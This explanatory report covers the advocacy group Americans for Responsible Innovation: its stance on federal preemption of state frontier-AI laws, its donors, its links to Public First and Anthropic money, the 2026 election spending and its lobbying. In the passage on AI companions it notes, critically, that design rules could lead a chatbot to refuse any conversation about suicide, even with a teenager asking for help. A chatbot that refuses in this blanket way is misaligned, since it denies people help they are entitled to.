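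ARI also harshly criticized the draft as a framework with no substantive requirements for model safety. Bullock called it the best federal frontier framework proposed so far, since it would let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks. But he found no clear way to make a developer act if an auditor judged its safeguards inadequate, and he too opposed passing the draft as written. He would have accepted federal rules on catastrophic risk that replaced only state rules on the same subject.

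### The FRONTIER Act's clause

The sponsors moved towards such a trade when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Its preemption clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. States would keep their laws protecting minors, their rules for deployers and users, and laws that apply to every industry. The clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). All three states had passed their laws before the bill was introduced, so the word "new" might lead a court to ask whether those older obligations survive.

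This change answered much of what ARI had said in June about children, workers and artists. Some critics of the earlier draft came round. Nat Purser, who had voiced concerns about it, praised the "narrower preemption" and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, in a statement that Capitol Releases carried. Carson welcomed the changes but, according to ARI, still had three objections to the clause:

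- **Timing.** Preemption would start immediately, while the market for private safety auditors would take years to develop.
- **Drafting.** Courts might apply the clause to ordinary safety laws for patients and consumers.
- **Duration.** Preemption would never expire.

The first objection is strong. Even the rules for licensing auditors would not be due until 180 days after the bill became law, so for at least six months there would be neither the state requirements nor a working federal replacement. As for the third, the sponsors gave up the June draft's three-year limit in order to narrow the clause. That draft would have overridden many more laws.

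On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. This is very close to ARI's blueprint. It would also largely answer Carson's complaint about duration, since a permanent floor does not stop states from doing more. It would not resolve his separate objection that developers decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model.

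Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan had not published the bill's full text by the end of November. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. Meanwhile, the state frontier laws remain in place, and the Justice Department can still challenge them in court.

### The case for one national rulebook

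In January 2026, a coalition asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily while lawmakers wrote a national framework. The coalition argued in R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) that because AI products cross state lines, a few states can end up setting rules for the whole country, including for people who never voted for those states' legislators. Large companies can afford to follow many sets of rules, but start-ups often cannot. The coalition added that fragmented regulation weakens the United States against its foreign rivals.

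The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The number enacted is a better measure of what companies have to comply with, and it is still large for one year.

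ARI replies that states have acted as a backstop while Congress stalled for two decades. It says it would not oppose a thoughtful federal framework merely for being modest, but that a weak one is no reason to restrict states. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, similarly recommended a strong federal floor and warned that preemption could entrench the industry's power. Temporary preemption also gives the companies that benefit from it little reason to help Congress finish the permanent law.

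The complaint about conflicting state rules is weaker for frontier AI laws than for laws on hiring software or chatbots, where thousands of small businesses may face different rules in each state. According to Bullock, the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical, and they apply to frontier developers, which can afford lawyers. Yet the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would preempt the frontier laws and leave most other state AI laws in place.

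National security is a better reason to preempt state laws on frontier AI. Bullock argued that the federal government has far more capacity for complex regulation than any state, and that only it can realistically run high-stakes security projects. When the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it relied on export controls because Congress had not given officials a procedure designed for such cases. ARI accepts much of this argument, which is presumably why its July conditions treat cybersecurity, weapons and loss of control differently from everything else.

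### State frontier laws and the 50-state programme

In its blueprint, ARI defends the three state frontier laws as "necessary steps", even though they do not ensure that safety frameworks are adequate. Bullock gave the example of xAI, which complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, but the audited company pays the auditor, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for the audits.

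ARI is therefore defending the states' power to pass stronger laws more than these three laws themselves. Bullock made a similar point about the Great American AI Act, arguing that its greatest harm would be to stop states from passing laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when AI would be more capable and its risks harder to deny.

In September 2026 ARI launched a programme to lobby for AI policy in all 50 states. It planned to hire a dozen people, starting with two, to track bills, advise legislators and respond to industry-backed proposals, according to Rocco in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Launches State-Level AI Advocacy Initiative*. Carson said companies were already investing heavily in the states and moving fast. He also wanted state laws to be "durable and constitutionally sound", which is sensible when the Justice Department is looking for laws to challenge. A dozen people would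 have about four states each, so ARI will have to concentrate on the states where important bills are moving.

### Children, workers and artists

The programme covers frontier risks and threats to workers, children and families. Harms that people already suffer are central to ARI's case for state laws, perhaps because legislators find them easier to explain to voters than catastrophic risk.

**Deepfakes.** Deepfakes are realistic fake images, audio or video. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025 (Steptoe, 2026), makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. But a victim can use it only after someone has published or threatened to publish the image. ARI wants states to be able to act earlier by requiring developers to train models that will not produce such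 images.

**AI companions.** Some chatbots act as friends or romantic partners, and children use them. ARI supports states' freedom to require that chatbots be unable to encourage self-harm or suicide. Critics of such laws point out that limiting minors' use of chatbots also cuts them off from useful things, such as homework help or a way to ask embarrassing health questions. This objection is strong against laws that keep minors out altogether but weaker against the design rules ARI describes, which still let teenagers use a safer chatbot. Design rules can still go wrong if a company responds by making its chatbot refuse any conversation about suicide, even with a teenager asking for help.

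**Scams.** The state lawmakers who wrote to Congress in November 2025 said that criminals were increasingly using AI to target older people. ARI's argument about development is less useful here because a fraudulent email can look just like an honest one, so a developer would struggle to train a model to write only honest ones. Laws aimed at fraudsters, and at the banks and phone companies they rely on, seem more promising.

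**Work and discrimination.** Employers use algorithms to choose whom to hire and sometimes to set pay. ARI argues that proving discrimination often requires records that only developers hold. Those records are needed to explain why a system rejected someone, but outsiders can often show that it treats groups differently by sending it matched applications. ARI also notes that states could ban employers from using AI altogether, but considers this a blunt and unlikely remedy.

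**Artists.** Several states protect performers from unauthorised copies of their voices and likenesses. ARI says a developer can prevent such copies only by training a model not to make them or by removing the artist's work from its training data. Developers can also use filters, as with chatbots, though people often find ways around them.

For all of these harms, ARI wants victims to be able to sue. It objected that the White House's March 2026 framework would ban state laws while also urging Congress not to create "open-ended" liability for harms to children. ARI called the combination "open season on the American public". Regulation and lawsuits can partly substitute for each other, since a company that faces no safety rules may still be careful if it expects to pay damages. Weakening both removes much of the pressure to be careful. Developers can reasonably reply that unpredictable damages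 might drive useful products off the market, especially those of small companies. One compromise would be to protect companies from lawsuits if they follow federal safety rules, but ARI rejects it. Under both its July conditions and its blueprint, victims could still sue a developer under state law even if it had obeyed every federal rule.

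## Who funds ARI, and how much influence does it have?

ARI takes money from foundations and individuals but not from companies. Its largest documented gift is a $3 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism that now calls itself Coefficient Giving. ARI has grown from eight employees in 2024 to more than 30 people, but AI companies still spend far more on lobbying. Other factors also contributed to most of the outcomes ARI has fought for.

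### Donors and budget

ARI is a 501(c)(4), the American tax category for "social welfare" groups. Such a group may lobby without limit and need not name its donors publicly, but gifts to it are not tax-deductible. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* names some of its donors, listing three organisations (Coefficient Giving, Omidyar Network and Inclusive Abundance Action) and several individuals, including Carson and Gastfriend, but gives no amounts. ARI refuses money from for-profit corporations and from outside the United States.

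Open Philanthropy is the only one of the three organisations whose own statements confirm that it funded ARI. Under its programme on risks from advanced AI, it announced $3 million over two years for general support, which ARI can spend as it chooses. Kindora, a database of grants, lists $2,948,728 from Open Philanthropy Action Fund to ARI in 2025, which is probably the same grant. Omidyar Network and Inclusive Abundance Action do not appear to have published what they gave.

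ARI's tax return for 2024, as compiled by Siviq, shows revenue of $5.2 million, up from $502,000 in 2023, and spending of $2.6 million, up from $23,000. But at the end of 2024 ARI was still waiting for $3.1 million in pledges and grants, and it had only about $265,000 in cash, enough for five weeks at that year's rate of spending. If most of the $3.1 million was the Open Philanthropy grant, one funder supplied more than half of the year's revenue. This is only a guess, because the public return leaves out donors' names.

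ARI's budget must have grown since 2024. Its payroll that year averaged about $169,000 per employee, and at that rate its current staff would cost nearly $6 million a year, more than its 2024 revenue. The estimate is crude because much of the 2024 payroll went to a few highly paid people.

The return also shows that Gastfriend worked full time and earned about $261,000, while his co-founder Carson worked ten hours a week without pay.

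In the 2024 launch letter, Carson and Gastfriend promised that ARI would be funded by individuals "rather than by industry". ARI still takes no corporate money, but its funding no longer comes only from individuals. This matters because a foundation usually has its own staff and policy goals, so it can press a grantee more effectively than most individual donors can.

Open Philanthropy also gave $3 million over two years to the Center for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that does research and education on AI policy. ARI owed this group $110,283 at the end of 2024, although ARI reported having no legally related organisations. Counting only ARI's own grant may therefore understate how much Open Philanthropy has given to closely connected work.

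### Do effective altruist donors steer ARI?

Some critics argue that effective altruist donors shape AI policy by paying for the groups that advise Congress. According to Longterm Wiki, Semafor included ARI in an October 2023 article on new think tanks influencing AI policy and noted ARI's connections to the "billionaire-backed" effective altruism movement.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry coalition Chamber of Progress, has made a similar complaint about Omidyar Network. He told Pluribus News that the network's strategy was to fund many nonprofits that "can create kind of an echo chamber". He was not talking about ARI. ARI's head of communications, Chris MacKenzie, used to work for him.

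The critics are right about where some of the money comes from. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of the Open Philanthropy network's funds, according to InfluenceWatch's *Open Philanthropy Advisors*. Both are directors of its Action Fund, as ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* shows.

ARI names the funder and the funder published the grant, so the funding is not secret. But ARI says its list of donors is incomplete, and the list doesn't include amounts, so a reader cannot tell whether a donor gave 1% of the budget or 60%.

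It is much harder to establish whether the money changes ARI's positions. There is no public example of ARI reversing a position after a grant. Gastfriend was an effective altruist years before he founded ARI, and he and Carson paid for its launch, so the funder may have chosen a group that already agreed with it. The funder would still have influence in that case, because its money helps ARI spread those views, even if it didn't change them.

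ARI's other donors further complicate the charge. One of them, Omidyar Network, announced a $30 million investment to put immediate AI risks ahead of existential ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). Many effective altruists would put existential risks first. ARI's campaigns for children, workers and artists fit Omidyar's priorities better than those of Open Philanthropy's AI programme. This could mean that ARI sets its own agenda, or that each donor gets some of what it wants.

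Neither Gastfriend nor Carson appears to have publicly replied to the criticism. ARI's closest answer is its general statement that it is "run fully independently of our donors," which outsiders have no good way to check. Publishing the size of each large gift and any conditions attached would help them do so.

### Carson, Public First and Anthropic's money

Carson's second role raises a sharper question about industry money. He and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, co-founded Public First, a political network that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The network includes super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Gastfriend does not appear to have a role in Public First, but he is treasurer of ARI's own, much smaller committee, ARI PAC.

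| Body | Legal type | Known funding | Part in elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | 501(c)(4) | Foundations and individuals | Reported no campaign activity in 2024 |
| ARI PAC | Traditional PAC | Individuals, up to $5,000 a year each | Gives directly to candidates |
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) | Over $80 million by June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic | Funds super PACs |
| Public First's three super PACs | Super PACs | Public First Action and individuals | Spend for or against candidates |

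Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments made AI policy. It gave another $20 million in July. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the first gift as money for candidates, but Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence an election.

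That restriction has limited force, because when Anthropic pays for public education, Public First Action can spend more of its other donations on campaigns. The group transferred nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC between April and June, Axios (2026) reported. It had plenty of other money for this, having said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave to elections directly, contributing $1 million of the $4.9 million that Public First (2026), the network's bipartisan super PAC, reported raising in the first half of the year.

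ARI and Public First are legally separate, and Anthropic's money went to Public First, but the two share a founder and much of an agenda. According to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026), Public First Action wants more transparency from AI companies, export controls on chips, and no preemption without a strong federal standard. ARI wants all three. ARI's rule against corporate money doesn't fully insulate it from industry, because its president helped found an allied group that has accepted $40 million from Anthropic, a company ARI wants the government to regulate.

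Some evidence suggests that this has not softened ARI's positions. Its blueprint would put binding rules on frontier developers, almost certainly including Anthropic. But a large developer may welcome rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to meet, so ARI's support for regulation does not prove that it is independent of Anthropic.

ARI PAC raises a milder version of the same issue. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which Gastfriend signed, shows that the PAC raised about $163,000 between January and early June and gave $107,000 to candidates and political committees. Democratic Representative Suzanne Bonamici and Republican Senator Jon Husted each received $1,000. Four donors gave $5,000 each in the last three weeks of that period, including one who worked at Anthropic. That personal gift does not break ARI's rule about corporations and is too small to buy much influence.

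### The 2026 elections

Public First's main opponent was Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light regulation and one set of national rules in place of state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

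The largest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target but did not get a winner who opposed regulation.

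After that, the networks became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found shortly before the vote that the networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, but that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. The biggest exception was in South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate. Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

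AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats, and most of the Republicans that either side backed lost, Stan reported. Public First described the results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. That is an overstatement, because Republicans backed by Public First also lost. The losses on both sides suggest that party mattered more than AI in many of these races. The elections are stronger evidence that AI money can fail than that voters chose ARI's policies.

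### ARI's presence in Washington

Organisations that lobby Congress must report their lobbying spending every quarter. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 for the third quarter of 2024. Longterm Wiki lists annual totals of $1.1 million for 2024 and $2.1 million for 2025.

These annual figures are approximate. Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying, puts ARI's total from April 2024 to early 2026 at $2.81 million, less than the two annual figures combined. Legis1's total may be too low, since it lists only $140,000 from ARI to the lobbying firm Navigators Global, while ARI's tax return shows $240,000 in 2024 alone. Longterm Wiki also has errors, and in one place confuses ARI with an "Alignment Research Institute". ARI probably spent around $3 million on lobbying over the two years.

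| Organisation | Period | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | All of 2025 | about $2.1 million |
| Anthropic | April to June 2026 | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | April to June 2026 | $1.2 million |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | April to June 2026 | $110,000 or $220,000 |

Anthropic spent almost as much in three months as ARI did in a year, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The 11 technology companies in that analysis and their trade associations would together match ARI's annual spending in less than ten days.

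Among organisations concerned with AI safety, however, ARI is a substantial lobbyist. Open Philanthropy Action Fund filed two reports of $110,000 each for the second quarter of 2026, according to Legis1, and it is unclear whether they describe the same payment. Even if they don't, the $220,000 total is less than half of ARI's quarterly average in 2025. The comparison is imperfect because the fund mainly makes grants and supports many causes.

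ARI spends much of its money on people who know Congress. Its *Team* page listed 36 people in November 2026, including both founders and one non-resident fellow. Doug Calidas, who leads its work with policymakers, was chief of staff to Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar. He earned $463,000 in 2024, far more than Gastfriend. Mitch Kominsky, a vice president of government affairs, advised Republican Senator John Barrasso on technology policy. Other staff have worked for the Democratic National Committee and the conservative Heritage Foundation.

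Democrats seem to outnumber Republicans in ARI's senior jobs. Satya Thallam no longer appears on the team page. He held posts in the White House and the Senate and is a fellow at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, according to FAS's *Satya Thallam*. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the same think tank, advises ARI, as does the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The advisers have no formal authority over ARI's positions.

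ARI's latest outside hires, Jonathan Hale and Narda Jones, brought congressional connections as well as technical expertise. Neil Hill Global Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* shows that both worked for Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell and for the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much AI legislation. Legis1 wrongly said that neither had worked in Congress and interpreted the hires as a bet on technical expertise over connections.

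ARI also finds allies outside the AI safety movement. *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Republican Senator Todd Young's office, includes Carson's endorsement of a bill by Young and Cantwell to strengthen federal AI research and standards. A software trade group and an arm of ITIF, which has argued against ARI on chip exports, also supported the bill. Such alliances are easiest when a bill funds research and sets voluntary standards, and they tend to break down over binding rules.

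### Which outcomes can be traced to ARI?

ARI can take direct credit for many of its activities, such as advertisements, petitions and letters. In 2025 it helped organise a letter against the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The 260 state lawmakers who signed it were split almost evenly between the parties. Gastfriend does not appear to have testified to Congress on AI.

It is harder to credit ARI with what Congress and the administration then did. The Senate voted against the moratorium by too wide a margin for any single group to have decided the outcome, and ARI was one of many opponents of adding preemption to the defence bill later that year.

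The limits of ARI's influence are clearer on chip exports. The H20 restrictions came soon after ARI's letter, but the timing alone is little evidence that the letter caused them, and the administration later reversed the restrictions. The GAIN AI Act also failed. ARI's 2024 campaign to put the AI Safety Institute into law had not succeeded by February 2026, when senators were still introducing a bill to authorise its successor.

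ARI's strongest claim to influence is over Lori Trahan's move towards a federal floor, because it had campaigned against her earlier draft in her home state. But state lawmakers and leading House Democrats had also opposed that draft, and her party had just won the House, which gave her less reason to make concessions to Republicans. ARI probably contributed to the change, but there is no public evidence that the change depended on ARI's campaign.
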